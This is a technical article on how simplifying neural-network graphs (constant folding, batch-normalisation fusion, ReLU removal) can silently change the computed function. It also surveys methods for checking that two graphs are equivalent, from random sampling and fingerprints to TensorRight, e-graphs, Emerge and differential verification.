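A tool that folds constants also has to choose which arithmetic to use. Suppose a file computes $c = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ from three constants and adds $c$ to the input $x$. Over the reals, $c = 1$. A tool that folds in single precision stores 0, so the folded graph returns $x$ instead of $x + 1$. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, a verifier for real arithmetic can then prove that the output is at most 1, although the original function reaches 2 over the reals. The folded graph still matches the original program in single precision.

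Exported graphs often include operators that compute tensor sizes. Where possible, DNNV replaces a common sequence of five operators (Shape, Gather, Unsqueeze, Concat, Reshape) with a single Flatten. A size is constant only if the file fixes it. If the file leaves the batch size open and a tool assumes it is one, the new graph may fail on larger batches or arrange their values differently.

Identity removal deletes operations that return their input unchanged, such as adding 0, multiplying by 1 or reshaping a tensor to the shape it already has. The deletion is correct only if the operation preserves the tensor's shape as well as its values. ONNX's Add repeats the smaller tensor to match the larger one, so adding a 2 × 3 array of zeros to a vector of three numbers returns a matrix with two copies of the vector. If a tool deletes this Add because it only adds zeros, the next node receives a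 vector instead of a 2 × 3 matrix.

DNNV also moves activation functions backwards past reshaping operations, which makes later patterns easier to recognise. The move is correct for ReLU and other functions that act on each number separately. Softmax divides by a sum over several numbers, so moving it past a reshape can change which numbers it adds up.

### Affine layers

A programmer who writes a layer as a matrix product and a sum gets a MatMul node followed by an Add node. A tool can combine them into one Gemm node:

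$$XW + b = \mathrm{Gemm}(X, W, b),$$

with both scaling factors equal to 1 and no transposition. The product must be a matrix, because MatMul accepts stacks of matrices and Gemm didn't until recently. SlimONNX converts every model to opset 20, where this restriction applies, and skips the fusion if the product has three or more dimensions, as it often does in transformers. Gemm also requires $b$ to fit the shape of the product, whereas Add can enlarge the product to fit $b$.

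A tool that ignores these shape conditions usually produces an invalid file, which a runtime should reject. A mistake in the transposition settings is harder to notice. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = (1, 0).$$

The correct product is $(1, 2)$, but with $W$ transposed it is $(1, 0)$. Since $W$ is square, the shapes match either way and the file remains valid.

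Two affine layers in a row also make one affine layer:

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

A tool can merge two linear layers into one only if no ReLU comes between them. For example, with $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = -1$ and no biases, a network with a ReLU between the layers returns 0 at $x = -2$, but the merged layer returns 2. If another node uses the first layer's output, the tool must keep that layer for it.

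Merging layers can make a network larger. Two layers that go from 1,000 values to 10 and back to 1,000 contain 20,000 weights, but the merged layer contains a million. The tool must also round the new weights to store them, so the merged layer usually matches the original pair only up to a small error.

DNNV merges consecutive Gemm nodes, and it can absorb a transposition into a later Gemm by reordering the weights.

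### Folding batch normalisation into the convolution before it

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant $a = s/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}$ and adds $b - a\mu$. Write the preceding convolution as $K * x + d$, where $K$ is the grid of weights and $d$ is the number it adds. The two operations together compute

$$a(K * x + d) + b - a\mu = (aK) * x + \big(a(d - \mu) + b\big),$$

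which is a convolution with weights $aK$ and added number $a(d - \mu) + b$. With $a = 1.5$, $\mu = 2$, $b = 1$ and $d = 4$, for example, the new added number is again 4. Each output channel has its own constants, so the tool multiplies the weights for each output channel by that channel's $a$. Padding causes no trouble in this order, because the convolution pads its input before either version does anything else.

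The formula requires batch normalisation to run in inference mode, with a fixed mean and variance. In training mode, an image's output depends on the other images in the batch, so no fixed weights can reproduce it. For example, with $s = 1$, $b = 0$ and a negligible $c$, a batch of two single-pixel images with values 2 and 0 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first image gets the value 1. If the second pixel is 4 instead, the mean becomes 3 and the first image gets −1.

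A tool needs to know the opset to determine the mode. Version 15 of the ONNX operator has a `training_mode` setting and version 6 has an `is_test` setting, both off by default. A node with neither setting therefore runs in inference mode under version 15 and in training mode under version 6. Version 7 also allows a separate mean and scale for every pixel, which a convolution can't absorb because it uses the same weights at every position.

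The batch normalisation must also be the only node that reads the convolution's output. Residual networks often send one result along two paths. Suppose a convolution outputs 3, batch normalisation doubles it to 6, and a later node adds the original 3 to get 9. If a tool folds the doubling into the convolution and connects both paths to the new node, both paths carry 6 and the sum becomes 12.

SlimONNX checks this condition by counting the nodes that use the convolution's output, and folds only if there is exactly one. Ma's published function for this check counts only nodes, so a tool needs a further check if the tensor is also an output of the whole network or if a VNN-LIB 2.0 query refers to it by name.

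The rewrite must also preserve the number type. Since version 14, ONNX has allowed the mean and variance to have a different type from the input, and version 15 extended this to the scale. In NumPy, multiplying single-precision weights by a double-precision scale gives double-precision weights, which don't match the convolution's single-precision input. After days of debugging, Ma traced output differences of about $10^{-8}$ to this mistake. SlimONNX now converts the new weights back to the original type.

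This conversion rounds the weights, so even a correct implementation usually changes the real-number function slightly, and transferring a proof requires a bound on the difference. Ma describes SlimONNX's standard as bit-exact equality "modulo floating-point rounding", but bit-exact equality and equality up to rounding are different relations, and folding generally achieves only equality up to rounding.

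SlimONNX can also fold batch normalisation into a Gemm when a Reshape lies between them. For example, if the Gemm produces eight numbers and the Reshape arranges them as two channels of 2 × 2 pixels, the first four columns of the weight matrix need the first channel's constants and the last four need the second channel's. Applying the constants in any other arrangement would produce a valid file with the wrong weights.

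### Batch normalisation before a padded convolution

When batch normalisation comes before the convolution, folding can go wrong at the edges. Take three inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Batch normalisation adds 1 to each. A convolution with weights $[1, 1, 1]$ then pads the result with a zero at each end, so that it can centre its window on the first and last values. It receives

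$$0,\quad x_1 + 1,\quad x_2 + 1,\quad x_3 + 1,\quad 0$$

and adds up every three neighbours. The middle output contains the added 1 three times, but each border output contains it only twice, because one of its three terms is padding.

A naive fusion removes the batch normalisation and adds 3 to every output to compensate, 1 for each weight. The new convolution pads the original inputs with zeros, so the border outputs also get 3 when they should get 2.

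| Output | Original | Naive fusion | Fusion with padding of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $x_1 + x_2 + 2$, in [1.8, 2.2] | $x_1 + x_2 + 3$, in [2.8, 3.2] | $x_1 + x_2 + 2$, in [1.8, 2.2] |
| Middle | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3$, in [2.7, 3.3] | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3$, in [2.7, 3.3] | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3$, in [2.7, 3.3] |
| Last | $x_2 + x_3 + 2$, in [1.8, 2.2] | $x_2 + x_3 + 3$, in [2.8, 3.2] | $x_2 + x_3 + 2$, in [1.8, 2.2] |

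A sound verifier proves that all outputs of the naively fused network are at least 2.5, since none falls below 2.7. The proof is correct for that network, but the property is false for the original network at every input in the region, because its first and last outputs never exceed 2.2.

Padding with −1 repairs the fusion, because batch normalisation would have turned −1 into 0, the value that the original convolution saw at the edges. In general, the padding value $t$ must satisfy $at + b - a\mu = 0$, so

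$$t = \mu - \frac{b}{a}.$$

This value can differ between channels, but ONNX's Pad operator fills a tensor with a single constant, so a tool may have to pad the channels separately. If $a = 0$, no suitable value exists unless $b$ is also 0. Another repair is to leave the padding at zero and add a different number at each position, here 2, 3 and 2. A convolution's bias is the same everywhere in a channel, so it can't store these numbers, but a separate Add node can.

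Without a repair, the fusion is correct only if the convolution has no padding or batch normalisation maps 0 to 0. The second condition requires $b - a\mu = 0$, so $b = 0$ alone isn't enough, since a non-zero mean also shifts the values.

The fault shows up on every input to the small network, but it can be easy to miss in an image classifier. The outermost pixels make up about 1.8% of a 224 × 224 image. If a later layer averages over the whole image, an error of 1 in those pixels changes the average by about 0.018, which often won't change the predicted class.

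Ma ran into this fault and switched the fusion off in SlimONNX's settings for a competition benchmark of image-generating networks, accepting a slightly larger graph to avoid wrong outputs. A comment in the settings notes that the fusion fails with padding, and the documentation warns users not to enable it unless they have checked their models.

In one passage, Ma writes that the fault occurs when the convolution comes before the batch normalisation. The formula in the previous section shows that this order is safe, so the passage probably has the two reversed. Ma also describes the remedy inconsistently, writing in one place that SlimONNX skips the fusion when it detects padding and in another that it disables the fusion for the whole benchmark without checking for padding.

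The same settings also leave enabled a related fusion, which merges batch normalisation into a following transposed convolution. Transposed convolutions spread each input over several outputs and are common in image generators. With weights $[1, 1, 1]$, three inputs produce five outputs, and if batch normalisation adds 1 to each input, the outputs increase by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Even without padding, a single constant added to every output can't reproduce that pattern. The fusion is safe on this benchmark only if the code corrects the edges or the networks never need the correction.

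DNNV avoids the fault with a stricter condition. If batch normalisation has no suitable layer before it, DNNV turns it into a 1×1 convolution. It merges this convolution with the next one only if neither uses zero padding.

### Removing ReLUs that never switch

A ReLU whose input is never negative on the input region can be deleted without changing any output there. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the input of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2)$ lies between 1 and 3, so the graph can compute $x + 2$ instead. At $x = -3$, outside that region, the original returns 0 and the new graph returns −1. For $x$ between −4 and −3, a verifier could correctly prove that the new graph's output is at most −1, but the original returns 0 throughout that range.

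Zhong and colleagues call the result of their reduction method REDNet. The method deletes every ReLU whose input is never positive, because its output is always 0. It merges the always-active ReLUs into a smaller group rather than simply deleting them, because their inputs would then have to bypass a layer, and many verifiers accept only networks in which each layer feeds the next.

In the paper's example, the two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1. Three ReLUs are always active, and their combined contribution to the first output is $x_1 - x_2 + 1$. This can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would change any negative value, so the method adds 1, passes $x_1 - x_2 + 2$ through a single ReLU, and subtracts 1 afterwards. The contribution to the second output, $3x_1 + x_2 + 7$, is always positive and passes through a second ReLU unchanged, so two ReLUs replace the original three.

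In general, the number of merged ReLUs equals the number of neurons in the next affine layer. If 900 of 1,000 ReLUs are always active and the next layer has 10 neurons, the 900 merge into 10, leaving 110 ReLUs. The method starts with the last hidden layer, because the output layer is usually small, and works backwards so that each layer is followed by a small one.

Zhong and colleagues use the same trick to convert residual networks into plain sequences of layers. To carry a value past a ReLU, they add a constant large enough to make it nonnegative and subtract the constant later. The constant depends on the input region, so this conversion is also valid only in that region. The identity $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ would work for all inputs, but it needs two ReLUs for each value.

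Deciding whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so the method relies on bounds from linear bound propagation. Loose bounds only leave some stable ReLUs in the network, but bounds that are too narrow may lead the method to delete a ReLU that does switch, which makes the new network wrong. The bounds must hold for the whole region, so Zhong and colleagues exclude bounding methods that also use the assumptions of a branch or the condition on the outputs. A ReLU that is stable under such an extra assumption may switch on other inputs. A reduced network that is valid on a region is also valid on every part of it, so branch and bound can use it on each part.

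They tested the method on 12 image classifiers with about 30 robustness properties each, after removing properties known to be false. The method reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case. The table shows five of the networks, with the average time α,β-CROWN needed for properties it could decide within 300 seconds on both the original and the reduced network.

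| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after, average | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.53 s | 89.81 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 7,019 | 38.66 s | 22.35 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.93 s | 19.97 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.25 s | 30.84 s |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.29 s | 5.68 s |

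Over all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN became 1.52 times faster on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335. VeriNet, another complete verifier, became 1.65 times faster, and PRIMA, an incomplete one, became 1.99 times faster.

These gains are much smaller than the reductions in size. The largest network lost more than 97% of its ReLUs, but α,β-CROWN became only about 2.5 times faster on it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because the method turns convolutions into fully connected layers, which can take longer to compute, and because the new structure may lead a verifier to choose different branches. They also suggest that the computation needed for α,β-CROWN's bounds depends less on the number of neurons than it does for PRIMA's.

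For some tools, being able to process the network at all mattered more than speed. VeriNet couldn't load two of the convolutional networks and PRIMA crashed on one residual network, but both could analyse the reduced versions.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the reduced network equals the original on the chosen region in real arithmetic. Their program computes the new weights in floating point, so the equality isn't exact in practice. They suggest using higher precision to reduce the error, but the error would still have no proven bound.

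### SlimONNX in practice

SlimONNX applies its rewrites one after another, each taking a model and returning a new one, so users can switch off individual rewrites or inspect the graph between steps. The tool has ready-made settings for 23 benchmarks from the 2024 competition. Ma reports that it processed all of them without crashing and that onnxruntime could load every result, which shows that the files are valid. Ma also compared outputs on sample inputs, but neither test proves that the original and simplified models compute the same function. The article gives no verification times, so it's unclear how much the simplified graphs help.

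Early versions of the program sometimes produced different graphs from the same model. Ma attributes this to the order in which the program read the weights, and fixed it by sorting the weights by name. Such differences can make a verifier's results hard to reproduce, even if the graphs are equivalent.

Ma also describes a problem that seemed to come from ONNX. A model exported with opset 16 passed a comparison of outputs after optimisation, but verification later failed because of differences of about $10^{-8}$. Ma concluded that batch normalisation handles the small constant under the square root differently in opset 17, so the same formula rounds differently. The differences disappeared after the ONNX package was upgraded from version 1.16 to 1.17.

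ONNX's change log doesn't support this diagnosis. It lists versions 1, 6, 7, 9, 14 and 15 of batch normalisation, so files with opsets 16 and 17 both use version 15. The inference formula, including the small constant, is also the same in versions 14 and 15.

The article may have confused ONNX package versions with opset versions, which ONNX's *API Reference* lists separately. Package 1.16.0 introduced opset 21, according to ONNX's *Releases*, and the release notes for package 1.17.0 list opset 22. Upgrading from package 1.16.0 to 1.17.0 is therefore not a change from opset 16 to 17.

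The differences may still have been real. They could have come from a change in the package's code or in the runtime, or from the error with number types, which produced differences of the same size. In any case, it is sensible to pin the exact versions of ONNX and onnxruntime, as Ma does, because an update can change how software rounds even when the operator's definition stays the same.

### Faults in widely used optimisers

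Optimisers outside verification apply many of the same rewrites. The ONNX Optimizer, the official tool for simplifying ONNX files, has 47 passes, each of which performs one kind of rewrite. By default, it applies the passes that fuse or eliminate nodes. The popular ONNX Simplifier builds on it.

Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, tested it on 130 published models by differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. They optimised each model, ran it and the original in onnxruntime, and compared the outputs. For image models they used 5,500 photographs. When the optimiser crashed or the results differed, they repeated the test with one pass at a time to find the cause. (Louloudakis (2026), in *DiTOX*, presented the same work under a new name at a compiler conference, with the same fault rates.)

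With the default passes, the optimiser crashed or produced an unusable file for 12 of the 130 models. Including the optional passes raised this to 31. Outputs differed for 34 models: 28 of 93 classifiers, 5 of 30 models that locate objects in images, and 1 of 7 language models. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unknown. Twelve caused crashes, two changed outputs, and one only produced warnings.

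The predicted class never changed on the test images, but the order of the five or ten most likely classes sometimes did. For one version of the classifier ResNet-50, the top five differed on 2% of the images and the top ten on 13%. Most models had far smaller differences. In six of the 13 model families that Louloudakis and Rajan list, the rankings differed on at most 0.02% of the images.

Louloudakis and Rajan expected no differences, because the optimiser doesn't change the number format. But a rewrite can change the rounding without changing the format, and rounding can swap the order of two nearly tied classes. That could explain a different ranking on one photograph, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences on 13% of the photographs.

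One of the two bugs that changed outputs was in the pass that folds batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. In some models, the pass left the convolution unchanged and wrote out the batch normalisation formula as several separate nodes. This is algebraically correct, but it makes the graph larger and changes the rounding. One image classifier then ranked its ten most likely classes differently on 1% of the images. In another model, the pass stored a weight twice under one name, and the model crashed when run.

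The other bug affected 11 of the 13 families. The optimiser silently raised the file format's version number (which is separate from the opset and package versions) from 3 to 4. Louloudakis and Rajan identify this as the cause but don't explain how it changes the outputs. The runtime may use the version number to decide whether stored weights are constants, and therefore which of its own optimisations to apply. In that case, the differences would come from a second round of rewriting inside onnxruntime.

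Optimisation can leave a model's predicted classes unchanged without preserving every other property. For two versions of the YOLOv3 object detector, the original and optimised models almost always agreed on which objects were present, but the boxes they drew overlapped by only 84.81% on average. A proof about the position of a box in one model would therefore provide little information about its position in the other.

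These rates apply to models from one collection, with opsets from 7 to 12, and to the passes of one optimiser. Other tools have similar bugs. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATest, which generates test networks designed to trigger optimisations. In a comparison with four other testing methods, it found 29 previously unknown bugs in the compiler TVM and 13 in onnxruntime, while the best of the others found 5 and 2. Optimisations caused 22 of the TVM bugs and 8 of the onnxruntime bugs. The test networks are artificial, so these counts don't show how many ordinary models the bugs affect. But VNN-COMP's organisers use onnxruntime to replay counterexamples, so a bug in one of its optimisations could lead them to accept a false counterexample or reject a genuine one.

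## How equivalence between two graphs is established

Because widely used optimisers contain bugs, anyone who relies on a rewritten graph needs evidence that it still computes the original function. The simplest check is to run both graphs on some inputs and compare the outputs. A proof provides stronger evidence. Proving a rewrite rule correct covers every later use of the rule, but does not show that the optimiser applies it correctly. Proving two finished graphs equivalent avoids this problem because the result holds regardless of how the optimiser produced them, but it covers only that pair. Pruned and quantised networks compute a slightly different function from the original, so a proof can only bound the difference.

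### Running both graphs on samples

*SlimONNX* describes a test that runs the original and the simplified model on ten random inputs in onnxruntime. It accepts two outputs $u$ and $v$ if

$$|u - v| \le 10^{-6} + 10^{-5}\,|v|.$$

For an output of 10, this allows a difference of about 0.0001. Elsewhere in the article, Ma warns that a change a million times smaller, $10^{-10}$, could invalidate a verification result.

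Ten samples are enough to catch a mistake that affects every input, such as the naive fusion of a batch normalisation with a padded convolution. They are far too few for a mistake confined to a small part of the region. Suppose a tool wrongly decides that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.998)$ never switches on $[-1, 1]$ and deletes the ReLU. The two graphs then differ only for $x$ below −0.998, which is 0.1% of the range. Ten uniform samples all miss this part with probability

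$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.99.$$

Finding it with a probability of 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

Unlike most proofs, a sample test accounts for rounding, because it runs both programs in floating point. But the results apply to one machine and one version of the runtime, which may rewrite both graphs before running them.

### Random fingerprints

Random tests are much more powerful when the graphs use only addition and multiplication, because such a graph computes a polynomial in its inputs and weights. Two different polynomials in one variable are equal at only finitely many points, so they can't agree on 99.9% of an interval.

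The test becomes exact if it replaces real numbers with a finite field, for instance the whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ for a prime $p$, where every result wraps around at $p$. This arithmetic never rounds, so the test needs no tolerance. A tool gives each variable a random value from the field and computes the output, which serves as the graph's fingerprint. If the two polynomials differ and their difference has degree $d$, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that

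$$\Pr[\text{the fingerprints match}] \le \frac{d}{p}.$$

For example, suppose a tool should turn $(x + y)z$ into $xz + yz$ but produces $xz + y$. The difference is $yz - y = y(z - 1)$, which has degree 2 and is zero only if $y = 0$ or $z = 1$. With $p = 2^{31} - 1$, a single random test has about a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the mistake.

The bound doesn't extend to ReLU, because numbers that wrap around have no meaningful sign. A tool can treat ReLU as an unknown function and check that both graphs give it the same input, but it will then miss equalities that depend on what ReLU does, such as $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Matching fingerprints also provide no information about rounding.

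### Proving a rule for every tensor shape

A rewriting tool applies the same rules repeatedly, so it makes sense to prove each rule once. The proof should cover tensors of any size and any rank (the number of axes, which is 2 for a matrix). *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this for rules from XLA, a compiler used by TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. XLA's developers had no proofs of these rules. They relied on unit tests and restricted some rules to cases that were easy to reason about.

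A rule that is correct for one rank can be wrong for another. In an example by Arora and colleagues, one side of the rule keeps the first half of the entries along each axis, and the other side keeps every second entry. Both sides then zero every entry whose index is at least 1 along every axis, counting from 0. For the vector $(a, b, c, d)$, the two sides keep $(a, b)$ and $(a, c)$, and both then produce $(a, 0)$. For a 4 × 4 matrix, both sides keep a 2 × 2 matrix and zero only its bottom right entry. The top right entry comes from column 1 on one side and column 2 on the other, so the results differ.

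TensorRight's method is easiest to follow on a rule that merges two paddings:

$$\mathrm{pad}(\mathrm{pad}(Y, l_1), l_2) = \mathrm{pad}(Y, l_1 + l_2), \qquad l_1, l_2 \ge 0.$$

Here $\mathrm{pad}(Y, l)$ puts $l$ zeros in front of the entries of $Y$ along each axis, and $l$ may differ from axis to axis.

The user writes the rule in TensorRight's language. Axes that play the same role form a group, which can stand for any number of axes. TensorRight then computes the value of each side at an arbitrary position $a$. The left side is $Y[a - l_1 - l_2]$ if $a \ge l_2$ and $a \ge l_1 + l_2$, and 0 otherwise. The right side is $Y[a - l_1 - l_2]$ if $a \ge l_1 + l_2$, and 0 otherwise. Each condition must hold along every axis in the group.

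Next, TensorRight calculates how many axes it has to check. Suppose the rule fails for a tensor with three axes. At the position where the two sides differ, a true condition stays true when an axis is removed, and a false condition stays false as long as one axis along which it fails remains. The rule has two distinct conditions, so at most two axes have to stay, and removing the third leaves a counterexample with two axes. The same argument works for any higher rank, so the rule is correct for all ranks if it is correct for ranks 1 and 2.

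In general, each condition can require one axis to stay. If the rule reads the same tensor at several positions, each pair of positions can require another, because two different entries must not collapse into one. For $m$ conditions and $n$ positions in one tensor, the sufficient rank is

$$m + \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

or 1 if this is zero. If the rule involves several tensors, TensorRight adds up the pairs for each. If it has several groups of axes that can vary independently, TensorRight checks every combination of ranks up to their limits.

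Finally, an SMT solver searches for a counterexample at each of these ranks. The axis sizes are arbitrary whole numbers, and $Y$ is an unknown function from positions to values. The solver must also show that both sides have the same shape and never read outside a tensor. It finds no counterexample for the padding rule, but it would find one without the condition that $l_1$ and $l_2$ are at least 0, because negative padding removes entries. With $l_1 = -1$ and $l_2 = 1$, the left side turns $(x, y)$ into $(y)$ and then $(0, y)$, while the right side leaves $(x, y)$ unchanged.

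### Which XLA rules TensorRight proved

Arora and colleagues tried to express and prove all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier.

| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by entry, basic arithmetic | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Entry by entry, functions such as the exponential | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums over axes, including matrix products and convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
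| Dependent on memory layout, such as reshape | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

TensorRight proved 108 of the 115 rules in less than a second each, and the slowest took 23.33 seconds. One combination of ranks was enough for 110 rules.

More than half of the 54 rules that TensorRight couldn't express depend on memory layout. A reshape can merge any number of axes into one, so its effect on positions depends on the rank, and TensorRight can't treat the axes as a uniform group. For the same reason, TensorRight can't express SlimONNX's folding of a batch normalisation into a Gemm across a Reshape. Other rules use operators that the solvers don't support, such as logarithms and powers, or that Arora and colleagues hadn't implemented. TensorRight could express six more rules but not prove them. Three ran into the solver's time limit, mostly because of division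 and remainders, and the other three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacks.

Sums are difficult because they can have any number of terms. TensorRight tries to show that both sides of a rule add up the same values, and the user has to suggest which terms on the two sides correspond. This worked for 13 of the 17 rules about sums that Arora and colleagues count as proved. For the other four, the user has to complete the argument by hand, so the total of 115 proved rules includes a few whose proofs aren't fully automatic.

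Earlier automatic tools covered far fewer of these rules. TASO could express 14 and prove six, and PET could express 18 and prove 16, both only for tensors of fixed rank and size. Neither supports rules with preconditions, which 61 of the 175 rules have. Researchers have also used the proof assistant Coq to prove rules for tensors of any shape, including rules with reshapes, but they had to write the proofs themselves.

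An automatic proof can also let a rule apply in more cases. XLA merges a padding into the following convolution only if neither inserts zeros between entries. In a code comment, the developers say they "cowardly refuse to think about it" otherwise. TensorRight proved a version without this restriction. For example, if the convolution spaces its input entries three positions apart, two zeros of padding in front of the input become 2 × 3 = 6 positions of padding in the merged convolution.

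TensorRight's proofs use whole numbers, truth values and real numbers, but not floating-point numbers. Two sums with the same terms are equal over the reals but may differ in floating point, where the order of addition matters. The proofs also cover only the rule as the user wrote it in TensorRight's language. The tool that applies the rule still has to find the right nodes, check the preconditions, infer the tensor shapes and calculate the new weights correctly.

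### Comparing finished graphs with an e-graph

Checking that the two graphs are equivalent after rewriting removes the need to trust the program that rewrote them. This check usually uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal into classes. When a rewrite rule applies, the e-graph adds the new form to the class and keeps the old one.

Take the graphs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2(x + y) - 2y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, and two rules:

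$$2(u + v) = 2u + 2v, \qquad (u + v) - v = u.$$

At first, the two arguments of ReLU are in different classes. The first rule puts $2x + 2y$ into the same class as $2(x + y)$. The subtraction can now use $2x + 2y$, which matches the second rule, so the e-graph merges the class of $2(x + y) - 2y$ with the class of $2x$. The two ReLU nodes now have equal inputs, so the e-graph merges them by congruence, which needs no rule about ReLU. The outputs are then in one class, which proves the graphs equivalent.

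An optimiser that replaces expressions instead of keeping every equivalent form can miss this proof. If it turns $2x + 2y$ into $2(x + y)$ because the second form has fewer operations, it can no longer cancel $2y$.

If every rule is correct, merging the outputs into one class proves the two graphs equivalent. If the outputs stay in different classes, the graphs may be different, or the e-graph may lack a rule needed to merge them. The kind of equality proved also depends on the rules. For example, the cancellation rule above is correct over the reals but not in floating point.

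### Emerge

Two implementations of a large language model can differ in so many ways that writing all the necessary rules by hand is impractical. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, a program that finds the rules it needs while comparing two graphs. Zhan, Xia and Hu applied it to models from two libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, which is optimised for fast execution.

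Emerge puts both graphs into one e-graph, runs them on the same inputs and stores the resulting values. It first matches the weights. The two versions of GPT-2, for example, store one weight matrix in transposed form, which Emerge discovers by comparing the numbers. It then looks for pairs of nodes with similar values. If no existing rule explains a match, Emerge searches for a set of earlier classes on which both nodes depend, and replaces these with variables to obtain a general rule. For GPT-2, this gives

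$$\mathrm{linear}(a, c^{\mathsf T}, b) = \mathrm{addmm}(b, a, c),$$

where both sides compute $ac + b$.

Emerge checks each new rule before using it. It uses an SMT solver for rules about simple arithmetic and operations that rearrange tensors. One such rule equates cutting a tensor into pieces of width 512 with cutting it into three equal pieces, and Emerge adds the condition that the tensor is 3 × 512 wide. For other operators, including fused attention code that it can't analyse, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs that satisfy the preconditions. Even the rule about `linear` and `addmm` is supported only by such tests.

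Zhan and colleagues report that Emerge established equivalence for all five pairs of models believed to be correct, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The five comparisons used 86 rule instances, of which Emerge proved 64 and only tested the other 22. These 22 include most of the rules about attention, which all these models use, so the results are probably not complete proofs for any of the five pairs.

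Emerge's tolerance is a further weakness. By default, Emerge treats two tensors as matching if their values agree to within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. This is harmless for intermediate results, since a rule must still justify the merge, but Emerge merges matching weights without one. If the same tolerance applies to weights, a tool could change each weight by 0.005 and Emerge might still report the models as equivalent. That guarantee would be too weak for a robustness proof with a small margin.

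Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and located six of them exactly, while TTrace, which compares intermediate values of two runs, detected seven. Emerge also found eight previously unreported bugs, all of which developers confirmed. One was a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention weights, which some versions of the attention code silently ignored. Two of the three bugs that Emerge missed were in branches that the test inputs didn't trigger, and the third was in the code that loads the weights, outside the captured graph. An equivalence result from Emerge likewise covers only the branches that ran, and it depends on PyTorch's tool for capturing the graph.

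### Formal and probabilistic checks in a superoptimiser

A superoptimiser searches many alternative graphs for a fast one, so it needs a quick way to discard those that don't compute the same thing as the original. In *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?*, Comblik, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues (2026) adapted the superoptimiser Mirage to a Huawei processor and kept two such checks, one using an e-graph with hand-written rules and the other comparing fingerprints.

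The e-graph check was fast enough to be the default. It can reject a correct graph because a rule is missing, but for a superoptimiser such a rejection only means losing a possible improvement. Every new operator also requires new rules. The fingerprint check needs no rules for particular rewrites and can detect equalities that nobody anticipated, but a match is only probabilistic evidence of equivalence. It was too slow on the host processor because it executes every operator of every candidate, so Comblik and colleagues suggest running it on the accelerator.

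Neither check covers the program that the compiler generates from the chosen graph. Comblik and colleagues tested that program separately by comparing outputs to within a tolerance of 0.01.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Rules and e-graphs can't relate a pruned network to the original. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and more training often follows, but no algebraic rule equates a network with weight 1 and a network with weight 0.9. Quantisation changes the weights too. The only way to relate such a network to the original is to prove a bound on how far their outputs can differ, or to prove that they choose the same class.

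One could bound the outputs of both networks separately and subtract the bounds, but this ignores the fact that both receive the same input. Differential verification instead follows the difference through the two networks, layer by layer. For one weight in each network, it uses the identity

$$w_1 a - w_2 b = w_1(a - b) + (w_1 - w_2)\,b.$$

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. If the weights are similar, both terms are small.

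Take two tiny networks with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad g(x) = 2.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x).$$

Separate intervals give $[0, 2]$ for $f$ and $[0, 1.89]$ for $g$, so $f - g$ could be anywhere in $[-1.89, 2]$. With differential verification, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by $0.1x$, which lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. ReLU never increases a difference, so the same interval holds after it. For the last layer,

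$$f - g = 2\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x)\big) - 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x).$$

The first term lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$ and the second in $[-0.09, 0]$, so $f - g$ lies in $[-0.29, 0.2]$. The true range is $[0, 0.11]$, so the bound is still loose, but it proves that the outputs differ by at most 0.29. Computing separate intervals for $f$ and $g$ only gives a bound of 2.

### The worst case, and networks with different structures

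In their 2021 paper, Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding $\varepsilon$-equivalence is coNP-complete by translating questions about one network into questions about two. A simple version of the idea starts with a network $N$ that has one output and asks whether the output always stays below $c$. Let $f = N$ and

$$g(x) = N(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(N(x) - c + \varepsilon).$$

The difference between $g$ and $f$ is the ReLU term, which reaches $\varepsilon$ exactly when $N(x)$ reaches $c$. The two networks are therefore $\varepsilon$-equivalent if and only if $N$ always stays below $c$.

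The result concerns arbitrary pairs of networks. If a few known rewrite rules turn one graph into the other, an e-graph can prove the two equivalent in seconds, even when verifying a property of either would be hard.

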